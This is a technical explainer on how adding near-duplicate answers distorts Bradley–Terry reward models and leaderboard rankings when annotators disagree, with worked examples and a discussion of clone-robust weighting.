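# How near-duplicate responses distort learned preference rankings, and how similarity weighting corrects it

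## What does a preference model estimate, and what is a near-duplicate response?

A preference model turns pairwise judgments ("this answer is better than that one") into a score for every answer. AI developers fit these models to annotators' choices and then train chatbots to produce high-scoring answers. Leaderboards rank language models in much the same way. The scores are meant to reflect what annotators prefer, but they also depend on which answers are in the collection. When annotators disagree, adding a near-copy of one answer can shift the scores of the others and even change which one ranks first. Duplicated candidates can cause a similar problem in elections, and in 1987 T. N. Tideman introduced a requirement that rules it out, called independence of clones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapted that requirement to preference models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*.

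### From one choice to a reward function

A preference model learns from choices between two answers. For each choice, an annotator reads a question, such as "Describe Paris", and two answers to it, then picks the better one. The method is appealing largely because people find this easier than ranking many answers or writing an ideal one.

These choices became important because of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) outlines the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, which is a function that takes an answer and returns a number, its reward. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. RLHF is now one part of a longer series of training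 stages that practitioners call post-training.

Training a reward model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise choices and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one ranking per prompt would give about 200,000 to 1.2 million choices. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports 82,000 preference pairs for its reward model. The open datasets used in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) total nearly 800,000 samples, of which 340,025 come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgments instead of a person.

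### The Bradley–Terry–Luce model

Choices are noisy. The same person may pick differently on another day, especially between two answers of similar quality. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model allows for this by giving each response $x$ a score $r(x)$ and setting the chance that $x$ beats $y$ to

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

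where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of ln 3, about 1.10, means that $x$ wins with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and a gap of ln 9 means 90%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds.

Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Under Luce's axiom of 1959, the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on which other options are available. So within the model, a third response does not affect how $x$ compares with $y$. Near-duplicates cause problems when someone fits the model to a population that does not obey it.

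### The standard fit and its penalty

Fitting means searching for the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. Let $p_D(x \succ y)$ be the share of the comparisons between $x$ and $y$ in a dataset $D$ that $x$ won. The standard fit is the set of rewards that minimizes

$$-\sum_{x,y} p_D(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2 .$$

The first sum is the negative log-likelihood (strictly, when every pair has the same number of comparisons). It runs over ordered pairs, so each pair of responses contributes one term for the wins of $x$ and another for the wins of $y$. Every response counts equally. The second sum penalizes large rewards, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

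Without the penalty, the problem may have many solutions or none. It can have many because adding the same number to every score leaves the gaps between scores, and so the predicted choices, unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless and can be removed in several ways. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted their rewards so that the answers written by their labelers had an average reward of zero. The penalty removes the ambiguity without a separate shift, because among all the shifted versions of a set of scores, the one that averages zero has the smallest sum of squares.

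A more serious problem is that a finite solution may not exist. Suppose $x$ won every comparison with $y$. A gap of 5 makes that record more probable than a gap of 4, and a gap of 6 makes it more probable still, so no finite gap fits best. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that a unique finite fit exists if and only if, however one divides the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that beat some response in the other. Real data often break this condition because many responses appear in only one comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with the penalty, a unique finite fit always exists.

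The regularization also shrinks the fitted rewards towards zero. With only the two responses above, and $x$ winning every time, the fitted gap is about 2.1 at $\lambda = 0.1$, a predicted win rate of 89%, and about 3.9 at $\lambda = 0.01$, or 98%. Values of $\lambda$ are not comparable between papers, because Siththaranjan and colleagues average the log-likelihood over pairs while Procaccia and colleagues sum it. In a large set of responses, the same $\lambda$ therefore shrinks the rewards much more in the averaged version.

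In the theory, each response has its own reward, which can be set independently of the others. In practice, the reward function is a neural network that takes the question and the answer as input, so it can also score answers that no annotator has seen. A large enough network can approximate the theoretical solution on the training data, but results about the standard fit apply to real reward models only as far as that approximation holds.

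### Annotators who disagree

Labelers in Ouyang et al. agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two very different populations would produce such a figure. In the first, all annotators share the same scores, and each picks the higher-scored answer in any pair with probability 84%. Two annotators then agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). In the second, choices have no noise, and on every pair 84% of annotators always pick one answer and 16% always pick the other. A dataset that pools everyone's choices anonymously looks the same in both cases.

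A mixed population is one with annotators of several types, whose scores for the same responses differ. Each type may follow its own Bradley–Terry–Luce model perfectly. If type $t$ makes up a share $q_t$ of the population and gives response $x$ the score $s_t(x)$, the population win rate is the average over types:

$$p^*(x \succ y) = \sum_t q_t\, \sigma\big(s_t(x) - s_t(y)\big).$$

This is an average of probabilities, and it differs from the probability that the average scores would give. Suppose half of the annotators prefer $x$ by a score gap of ln 9 and the other half prefer $y$ by a gap of ln 3. The first half pick $x$ 90% of the time and the second half pick it 25% of the time, so the population win rate of $x$ is 57.5%. The average gap in favour of $x$ is about 0.55, and a single annotator with that gap would pick $x$ 63% of the time.

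Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average scores from the win rates for every population, even with unlimited data. Their proof needs only two types of annotator and two responses. In one population, everybody prefers $b$ to $a$ by ln 2, so $a$ wins a third of the time. In another, half the annotators prefer $b$ by ln 100 and almost never choose $a$, while the other half mildly prefer $a$ and choose it 66% of the time. Again $a$ wins a third of the time overall. The average gap is 0.69 in the first population and 1.98 in the second, and making the first half's preference more extreme would widen the difference without limit. The argument depends on there being so few responses, because with more of them the extra win rates are sometimes enough to distinguish two mixtures.

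Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the annotator's choice but never reaches the reward model. In their example, a chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers without information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The fitted rewards follow the majority, so the chatbot learns to leave out the information that poorer students most need. Hidden context can also come from the instructions annotators receive. A well-known Anthropic dataset combines comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both has no input that distinguishes them.

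Developers usually still fit a single Bradley–Terry–Luce model because it is simple and they seldom know how many types of annotator there are. For ten responses, the model has only nine independent score differences with which to match 45 pairwise win rates. It can match the win rates of one type of annotator exactly, but generally not those of a mixed population. The fitted rewards are then a compromise among the pairs in the dataset.

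### Responses, embeddings and copies

The meaning of "response" depends on the application. In the simplest case, a response is a single answer to a fixed question. Most datasets cover many questions, so a response may also be a question–answer pair, though annotators then compare only pairs that share a question. On a leaderboard, a response is a whole language model, and each comparison is between one answer from each of two models.

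To speak of copies one needs a measure of similarity. An embedding is a vector of numbers that represents a text, and the programs that compute embeddings aim to give texts of similar meaning vectors that lie close together. The distance between two embeddings then measures how much two responses differ. An exact clone of a response has the same embedding as the original. Exact clones are rare among answers that a language model writes, and harmless once found, since an analyst can pool their data and treat them as one response. A near-duplicate, or approximate clone, has an embedding very close to that of the original. "Paris is a beautiful city on the Seine" and "Paris is a lovely city on the Seine" differ by one synonym and would make a typical pair. Among whole models, two lightly different versions of the same system might play this part. (Voting theory has no embeddings, and defines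 clones by where voters rank them.)

Closeness between embeddings would be of little use if annotators judged close texts very differently. Procaccia and colleagues therefore assume continuity: for some constant $K$, every annotator $i$ and all responses $x$ and $y$,

$$|s_i(x) - s_i(y)| \le K\,\lVert x - y \rVert ,$$

where $\lVert x - y \rVert$ is the distance between the two embeddings. Exact clones thus get equal scores from everyone. For near-duplicates the assumption gives a bound. If $K$ is 5 and the distance is 0.01, no annotator's scores for the two differ by more than 0.05. The logistic function never rises more steeply than 1/4, so the chances of the two against any third response differ by at most 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points. Averaging over annotators cannot enlarge that difference, and the bound therefore holds for the population win rates of a mixed population too.

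This assumption seems safe enough for descriptions of Paris, but it is doubtful for computer code. Code-Preference-Pairs, one of the training sources that *RightDiff* (2026) lists, consists of programs with deliberately inserted bugs, each paired with a corrected version. The two texts may be nearly identical, yet every competent annotator prefers the corrected one. If their embeddings are also close, the assumption holds only for an enormous $K$, which makes the bound very weak.

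### The question, free of sampling noise

Adding a second copy of an answer usually adds new data, because annotators compare the copy with other answers and their choices are partly random. Rewards may then shift simply because the dataset has grown, which is reasonable. To exclude this effect, Procaccia and colleagues work with representative datasets, in which the observed win rate equals the population win rate, $p_D(x \succ y) = p^*(x \succ y)$, for every pair of responses $x$ and $y$. With enough comparisons of each pair, any dataset comes close to this.

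Real datasets have far too few comparisons to be representative. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, and estimating the win rate for one pair to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 comparisons, so a representative dataset would need about 190 million. In chatbot training, each comparison often uses a new pair of answers, so each answer is compared only once. Representative datasets are an idealization that isolates one cause of distortion.

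Near-duplicates are common. Answers to one prompt often come from the same language model and resemble one another, and crowdworkers who choose their own topics return to popular ones. Procaccia and colleagues also warn of people who add copies on purpose to manipulate the result. Suppose a representative dataset covers a set of answers, and someone adds a near-duplicate of one of them, together with its true win rates. By continuity, those win rates are almost the same as ones already in the dataset, so they add almost no information about the annotators. Should the second copy change what the model learns about the other answers?

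## Why does adding a near-duplicate change the learned ranking?

In the standard fit, adding a near-duplicate changes what the model learns about the other responses and can change which response ranks first. When annotators have different preferences, one set of scores can't reproduce all the win rates between responses. The fit matches only each response's average win rate against all the responses in the dataset, apart from a small correction for the penalty. A near-duplicate adds another response to that average, so responses that do well against it gain and those that do badly lose, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

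### The balance equation

At the minimum of the objective, its derivative with respect to every reward $r(x)$ is zero. Each pair of responses $x$ and $y$ contributes two terms to the objective, one for the wins of $x$ and one for the wins of $y$. Write $p$ for the observed win rate $p_D(x \succ y)$ and $\sigma$ for the fitted win rate $\sigma(r(x) - r(y))$. The derivative of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$, so the two terms together contribute

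$$-p\,(1-\sigma) + (1-p)\,\sigma = \sigma - p ,$$

which is the fitted win rate minus the observed one. The penalty contributes $\lambda r(x)$. Summing over all opponents of $x$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sum_{y \ne x} p_D(x \succ y) = \sum_{y \ne x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \lambda\, r(x).$$

The average win rate of $x$ is the mean of $p_D(x \succ y)$ over all $m$ responses in the dataset, where $x$ counts as beating itself half the time. Adding that half to both sides and dividing by $m$ yields the balance equation:

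$$\mathrm{AWR}_D(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\, r(x).$$

The left side is the observed average win rate. The right side contains a penalty term and the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict. Each response has its own equation, and only one set of rewards satisfies all of them.

Procaccia and colleagues print this theorem with $\lambda$ where the objective requires $\lambda/m$. Their proof reuses the derivation for their weighted fit with every weight set to 1, which produces totals rather than averages. Converting the totals to averages also divides the penalty term by $m$. The previous section's case in which $x$ wins every comparison with $y$ and $\lambda$ is 0.1 confirms the correction. Minimizing the objective directly gives a gap of about 2.1 between the two rewards, as does the equation with $\lambda/m$, while the printed version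 gives about 1.6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also leave out a constant in the corresponding step of their proof. They average the log-likelihood over pairs but write this step with plain sums, so the factor on the reward there should be $\lambda m(m-1)/2$. These slips change the size of the rewards but not their order, since the factor is positive and the same for every response.

The derivation assumes that every pair has the same number of comparisons, or that the developer fits win rates instead of raw counts. Otherwise, each difference $\sigma - p$ is multiplied by the number of comparisons for that pair. A response compared mostly with weak ones may then win a high share of its comparisons but have only a modest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that annotators compare uniformly random pairs. A copy is then compared as often as any other response, so it counts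 as much as any other in every response's average.

### Ranking by average win rate

The ranking follows from the balance equation in one step. Hold the fitted rewards fixed and define

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} \sigma\big(t - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\, t .$$

The balance equation then becomes $\mathrm{AWR}_D(x) = G(r(x))$, with the same function $G$ for every response. Since the logistic function is strictly increasing, so is $G$. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

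Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result for preference data with hidden context. They call the average win rate the Borda count, after the voting rule, and show that the fitted rewards rank any two alternatives in the same order as their Borda counts. To prove this, they suppose that one response has a higher Borda count than another but not a higher reward, and derive a contradiction from the two zero-derivative conditions. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results that did not consider hidden context. Procaccia and colleagues later added the full system of equations, which determines the rewards as well as their order.

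The step from win rates to rewards depends on the logistic function having no flat stretches. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) studies a model in which the function may be flat in places, so two responses with different scores can have the same predicted win rates. It therefore recommends ranking by the Borda count instead of the scores, though the two rankings agree when the function is logistic.

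The Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it. A candidate's total divided by the number of voters is the sum of its head-to-head win rates, so ranking by Borda points gives the same order as ranking by average win rate. Noise in annotators' choices only makes the win rates less extreme.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when each annotator's choices are free of noise, a response's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of the collection that an annotator scores lower, averaged over annotators. A percentile depends on what else is in the collection, so adding poor responses can move a response from the 50th percentile to the 60th even though its quality hasn't changed.

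A small simulation tested this result. The responses were the numbers from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 had its own number as its score. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip made the score either twice the number or zero. The expected score of every response was therefore its own number, and a method that recovered expected scores would have ranked the responses near 1 highest. The fitted rewards instead followed the Borda count closely and fell sharply at 0.8. Calculated from the definition, the Borda count is 0.89 for a response at 0.79 but only 0.50 for one at 0.90. The 0.89 would be lower if a larger share of the responses lay above 0.8.

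Reward models inherit the Borda count's other weaknesses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, points out that the rule can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head. The rule is also known to be sensitive to copies, which violates the voting-theory requirement of independence of clones.

### An example with three types of annotator

Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which one copy changes the winner. There are three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three types of annotator with the following scores:

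| Response | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | ln 100 | ln 10 | ln 1 |
| $b$ | ln 10 | ln 1 | ln 100 |
| $c$ | ln 1 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

Each type has a favourite, a second choice and a last choice. A gap of ln 10 means odds of 10 to 1, so an annotator picks the favourite over the second choice with probability 10/11, and the second choice over the last with the same probability. The odds of picking the favourite over the last choice are 100 to 1.

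Types 1 and 2, together 70% of the population, prefer $a$ to $b$ at odds of 10 to 1. Type 3 prefers $b$ at odds of 100 to 1. The population win rate is therefore

$$p^*(a \succ b) = 0.7 \times \tfrac{10}{11} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{101} \approx 0.639 .$$

The same calculation for $b$ against $c$, with types 1 and 3 in the majority, again gives 0.639. Types 2 and 3 prefer $c$ to $a$, so $c$ beats $a$ with probability $0.6 \times \tfrac{10}{11} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{101} \approx 0.549$. The majority preferences form a cycle in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $c$ beats $a$. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because they would have to satisfy $r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a)$.

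A response's Borda score in this example is the sum of its win rates, including 0.50 against itself. Response $a$ scores 0.50 + 0.64 + 0.45 = 1.59, $b$ scores 1.50, and $c$ scores 1.41, so the fit ranks $a$ first.

If we now add an exact copy of $c$, with its true win rates, each response's score rises by its win rate against $c$. The score of $a$ rises by 0.45 and that of $b$ by 0.64, while $c$ gains 0.5 because annotators have no preference between it and its copy. The new scores are 2.04 for $a$, 2.14 for $b$ and 1.91 for each version of $c$, so $b$ now ranks first.

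Procaccia and colleagues report the Borda scores but not the fitted rewards, which can be calculated from the balance equation. With a negligible penalty and rewards this close to zero, $\sigma(t)$ is nearly $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4}$, so each response's reward is about four times the amount by which its average win rate exceeds one half.

| Response | Borda score, before | Reward, before | Borda score, after | Reward, after |
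|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.59 | 0.12 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| $b$ | 1.50 | 0.00 | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| $c$ | 1.41 | −0.12 | 1.91 | −0.09 |
| copy of $c$ | | | 1.91 | −0.09 |

Adding the copy does not change the annotators' own scores, which average 2.53 for $a$, 2.30 for $b$ and 2.07 for $c$ over the population. The first fit happens to put the responses in that order, and the second does not.

### Why $b$ gains from a copy of $c$

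A copy of $c$ is an additional opponent, so it raises a response's average win rate if that response's win rate against $c$ is above its current average. Response $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, so its average rises from 50% to 53%. Response $a$ loses to $c$ more often than it wins, so its average falls from 53% to 51%.

Copying a response can raise or lower its average win rate, because the copy is an equal opponent and moves that average towards one half. The average for $c$ was below one half, so it rises slightly, from 47.0% to 47.8%, whereas an average above one half would fall. The reward of $c$ rises from −0.12 to −0.09 only because the zero point shifts. The penalty makes the rewards average zero, and two of the four responses now have the lowest reward. Relative to $c$, the reward of $a$ falls from 0.24 to 0.13 and that of $b$ rises from 0.12 to 0.23.

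The ranking changes because the copy of $c$ makes the fit's errors against $c$ count twice. Before the copy is added, the fitted rewards predict that $a$ beats $b$ 53% of the time and $c$ 56% of the time. The true rates are 64% and 45%. The first prediction is 11 percentage points too low and the second is 11 points too high, so the errors cancel and the balance equation for $a$ holds. Once the error against $c$ counts twice, $a$ wins less often on average than the old rewards predict, so its reward has to fall. The errors for $b$ have the opposite signs, so its reward rises. The new fit predicts that $b$ beats $a$ 52% of the time, although annotators still choose $a$ over $b$ 64% of the time. If all annotators shared the same scores, the fit could match every win rate, and there would be no errors to count twice.

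Suppose that the three types of annotators choose without noise, so that type 1 ranks the responses $a, b, c$, type 2 ranks them $c, a, b$, and type 3 ranks them $b, c, a$. The average Borda scores are 1.1 for $a$ and 1.0 for $b$. A copy of $c$ appears next to $c$ in every ranking. Both $a$ and $b$ gain a point from type 1, who put $c$ last, and neither gains a point from type 2, who put $c$ first. Only $b$ gains a point from type 3, who put $c$ between $b$ and $a$. The averages become 1.5 for $a$ and 1.7 for $b$, so $b$ overtakes $a$. In effect, the Borda count measures how strongly an annotator prefers $b$ to $a$ by the number of responses ranked between them, so the copy of $c$ makes type 3's preference for $b$ look stronger.

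Copies affect leaderboards in a similar way, even when voters agree. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a "new competitor" effect, in which a very strong clone makes most existing models lose more of their comparisons and a very weak one makes them win more. They assume that all voters follow one Bradley–Terry–Luce model, so the only source of error is the limited number of votes. The effect on any model's chance of coming first is then at most of order $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair, so it disappears as votes accumulate. The three-type example already uses exact win rates, so more votes would not restore $a$ to first place.

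### How many copies it takes

Procaccia and colleagues add a single copy of $c$, but their win rates also determine how large a share of the dataset $c$ and its copies must have before $b$ overtakes $a$. Against an opponent that is a version of $a$ or of $b$, the win rate of $a$ is 0.139 higher than that of $b$. Against a version of $c$, the win rate of $b$ is 0.189 higher than that of $a$. If versions of $c$ make up a share $w$ of the dataset, $b$ comes out ahead of $a$ when

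$$0.189\,w > 0.139\,(1 - w), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w > 0.425 .$$

The threshold is thus about 42%, regardless of how the rest of the dataset is divided between $a$ and $b$. In the original set, $c$ makes up a third of the total, and adding one copy raises its share to a half. With two versions each of $a$ and $b$ and three of $c$, the share of $c$ is 3/7, or 42.9%, and $b$ leads narrowly.

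The same calculation works for other copies. The table gives the average win rates that result.

| Responses in the dataset | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.470 | $a$ |
| Extra copy of $a$ | 0.522 | 0.465 | 0.490 | $a$ |
| Extra copy of $b$ | 0.557 | 0.500 | 0.443 | $a$ |
| Extra copy of $c$ | 0.510 | 0.535 | 0.478 | $b$ |
| Extra copies of $a$ and $c$ | 0.508 | 0.500 | 0.492 | $a$ |
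| Four extra copies of $a$ | 0.513 | 0.420 | 0.515 | $c$ |

Any of the three responses can win, depending on which is copied. Adding one copy of $b$ does not help $b$ and increases $a$'s lead. If four copies of $a$ are added, $a$ loses first place, because $c$ beats each copy 55% of the time while $a$ wins only half the time against them. Someone who wanted to promote $b$ would therefore do better to add copies of $c$ than copies of $b$. To know which response to copy, they would need the win rates, or at least to know which response $b$ beats and $a$ does not.

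### Proof that the standard fit is not robust

Procaccia and colleagues' definition of robustness to approximate clones covers every response's reward, not only which response wins. For any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there must be a distance $\epsilon > 0$ such that adding a new response within $\epsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than $\delta$. The new response and the one it resembles must also receive rewards within $\delta$ of each other. The definition assumes that the dataset is representative both before and after the addition.

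The three-type example shows that the standard fit fails this requirement. The reward of $a$ is 0.12 above that of $b$ before the copy is added and below it afterwards. Reversing a gap of 0.12 requires at least one of the two rewards to move by more than 0.06, and in fact both do. If the tolerance $\delta$ is 0.06, no $\epsilon$ can keep the changes within it, because the copy is at distance zero from $c$ and so lies within every $\epsilon$.

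A stronger penalty does not prevent the reversal, because the order of the rewards depends only on the average win rates, which $\lambda$ does not affect. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty shrinks the initial gap between $a$ and $b$ to less than 0.01, but adding the copy still reverses their order. The same proof then works with a smaller $\delta$. The reversal matters more than the size of the rewards to a developer who uses the rewards to find the best answer, because the developer would now pick $b$.

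In this example, $b$ also wins if the new response is close enough to $c$ without being an exact copy. With an exact copy, the Borda score of $b$ exceeds that of $a$ by 0.099. Suppose instead that every annotator's score for the new response is within 0.19 of their score for $c$. The win rates of $a$ and $b$ against the new response then each differ from their win rates against $c$ by at most a quarter of that, or 0.0475. Together these differences can reduce the lead of $b$ by at most 0.095, so $b$ still wins. Under the continuity assumption with $K = 5$, every near-duplicate within a distance of 0.038 of $c$ meets this condition. An analyst who pooled data only across responses with identical embeddings would miss all of these except the exact copies.

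## When does a duplicate leave the ranking unchanged?

Adding a near-duplicate leaves the ranking unchanged when one set of scores can match every win rate in the population. In the three-type example, the copy of $c$ changed the winner because it made the fit's errors on comparisons with $c$ count twice, and an exact fit has no such errors. An exact fit exists if all annotators share the same scores, and also for some populations that disagree sharply. For other populations, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the dataset contains and how often each occurs, and copying a response is one way to change this.

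### One set of scores that fits every pair

Suppose that a single Bradley–Terry–Luce model with scores $s$ generated all the choices, and that the dataset is representative. Without the penalty, the balance equation for $x$ requires

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \Big[\, p_D(x \succ y) - \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) \Big] = 0 .$$

At the true scores, $r = s$, each bracketed term is zero, not just the sum. Each copy adds one more term to each equation, and that term is also zero at these scores, so the true scores still solve the equations however many copies are added. The solution is unique up to a constant added to every score, so the gaps between scores don't change.

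The rewards can still all shift by the same amount, because even a tiny penalty makes them average zero. If $a$ beats $b$ 90% of the time, their rewards are 1.10 and −1.10. Adding a copy of $b$ to the dataset changes them to 1.46 and −0.73, but the gap stays at 2.20. Procaccia and colleagues define robustness by limiting how much each reward can change, so strictly the standard fit fails their definition even here, although no predicted choice has changed.

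Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that fitting the model amounts to minimizing the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and fitted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero only when the two are equal. If some set of scores makes every divergence zero, it is the best fit however often each pair occurs. Otherwise, the best fit depends on the pairs' relative frequencies, which a copy changes.

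Under their condition for an exact fit, the odds that $x$ beats $y$ must equal $h(x)/h(y)$ for some positive function $h$. Odds must therefore multiply: if $a$ beats $b$ at 2 to 1 and $b$ beats $c$ at 3 to 1, then $a$ must beat $c$ at 6 to 1. In the three-type example, $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$ at about 1.77 to 1 each, so $a$ would have to beat $c$ at about 3.1 to 1, but $a$ loses to $c$ more often than it wins.

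### Populations that do not fit

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley–Terry–Luce models is not always a Bradley–Terry–Luce model itself. The mixture can fail to be one even when annotators don't have opposite tastes. Suppose half of them prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ at odds of 9 to 1, while the other half pick at random. Then $a$ beats $b$ 70% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 70% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry–Luce model with those rates would give odds of 5.4 to 1 for $a$ against $c$, but the true odds are 2.9 to 1. Adding a copy of $c$ reduces the fitted gap between $a$ and $b$ from 0.65 to 0.55.

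The order stays the same, though, and there is a simple test for when it must. In a representative dataset, the lead of $a$ over $b$ in average win rate is the average of

$$p^*(a \succ z) - p^*(b \succ z)$$

over all responses $z$, including $a$ and $b$ themselves. Copies change only how much each $z$ counts. If the difference is never negative, no amount of copying can put $b$ ahead. If it is negative for even one $z$, enough copies of that response will. A population in which every annotator scores $a$ at least as high as $b$ always passes this test.

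Mild preferences can also keep the ranking unchanged. If the three types keep their rankings but each step between neighbouring scores shrinks from ln 10, about 2.3, to 0.5, the cycle disappears. Now $a$ beats $b$ 51.6% of the time and $c$ 51.9%, and $b$ beats $c$ 51.6%. Response $a$ does better than $b$ against every opponent, as $b$ does against $c$, so copying can no longer change the ranking. The logistic function is nearly linear for small score gaps, so averaging preferences over the annotators gives nearly the same result as a single annotator with their average scores.

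### A penalty that does not vanish

With a fixed penalty, copies change the fitted gaps even when the model is correct. If $a$ and $b$ again have a true gap of 2.20 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the fitted gap is 1.54 with one version of $b$, 1.69 with two, and 1.99 with nine. Each copy adds comparisons, so the penalty has less effect relative to the data.

Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on how the developer writes the objective. If the log-likelihood is an average over pairs, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, adding pairs does not give the data more total weight, but each response takes part in a smaller share of them. Adding the second version of $b$ then reduces the gap from 1.54 to 1.24. The ranking stays the same under either objective, because the rewards still follow the order of the average win rates, and under a correct model a response with a higher true score is more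 likely to beat every opponent.

### Few comparisons

When data are scarce, adding a duplicate should change the rewards, because votes on the copy are further evidence about the original answer. Suppose that annotators choose $a$ over $b$ 60% of the time and that the dataset holds 25 comparisons of the two. There is a 15% chance that $b$ wins most of them by luck. If annotators also compare $a$ with an exact copy of $b$ 25 times, pooling all 50 comparisons reduces that chance to 6%.

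The robustness requirement therefore covers only representative datasets. Chatbot training collects few votes on any one answer, so a reward model learns about an answer largely from votes on similar ones. Collecting more votes reduces the errors from scarce data but not the errors from a model that does not fit.

### Unequal comparison counts

Real datasets seldom compare every pair equally often, so the balance equation weights each pair's bracketed term by its number of comparisons. These counts affect only the precision of the estimate if the model is correct, because every bracketed term is still zero at the true scores. If the model is wrong, they also affect which scores the fit converges to.

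An exact copy of $c$ has the same fitted reward as $c$, so its comparisons with $a$ and $b$ repeat terms that are already in the objective. Adding the copy therefore gives the same fit as keeping three responses and doubling the number of comparisons between $c$ and the other two. In the three-type example, doubling those comparisons makes $b$ the winner even though there is no duplicate for an analyst to find.

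Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a much smaller change is enough. Their analysis concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the argument carries over to standard fits. Two equally common types score three responses as follows:

| Response | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
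| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The developer draws opponents at random, with $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally likely. Head to head, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ just 50.2% of the time, but $y_1$'s win rate against $y_3$ is 5.5 percentage points higher than $y_2$'s. The order therefore reverses when $y_3$ makes up more than about 3.7% of the draws. For example, $y_2$ ranks above $y_1$ when that share is 2%, but below it when the share is 4%.

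### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists found a different problem with duplicates decades earlier, in choices among several options at once. It comes from Luce's axiom, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Reviewing Luce's book in 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a listener who picks a Debussy recording over a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. If the shop also offers the same symphony under another conductor, and the listener is indifferent between the two versions, the axiom makes the odds 3 : 2 : 2. The chance of choosing Debussy falls to 3/7, or 43%, so the listener is now more likely to choose Beethoven.

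In the best-known version, which Daniel McFadden popularized, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then paints some of its buses blue. The model gives every pair of options equal odds, so it predicts a third for each, and the car's share falls from 50% to 33%. A sensible prediction is 50% for the car and 25% for each colour of bus.

This happens even with one chooser, because the model treats the randomness in each option as independent. One can derive Luce's formula by adding a random bonus to each option's value and letting the chooser take the highest total. Two buses get two separate bonuses, so they have two chances to beat the car. But whatever makes the red bus attractive to a real commuter on a given morning also makes the blue one attractive.

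Pairwise data from the same commuter don't cause this problem. The commuter splits evenly between the car and the red bus, the car and the blue bus, and the two buses, so equal scores match all three rates exactly. Luce's formula goes wrong when one menu contains both copies, but here the commuter never sees both buses beside the car, so the second bus can't take any of the car's share. Pairwise fits go wrong when no single set of scores can match the win rates of different choosers.

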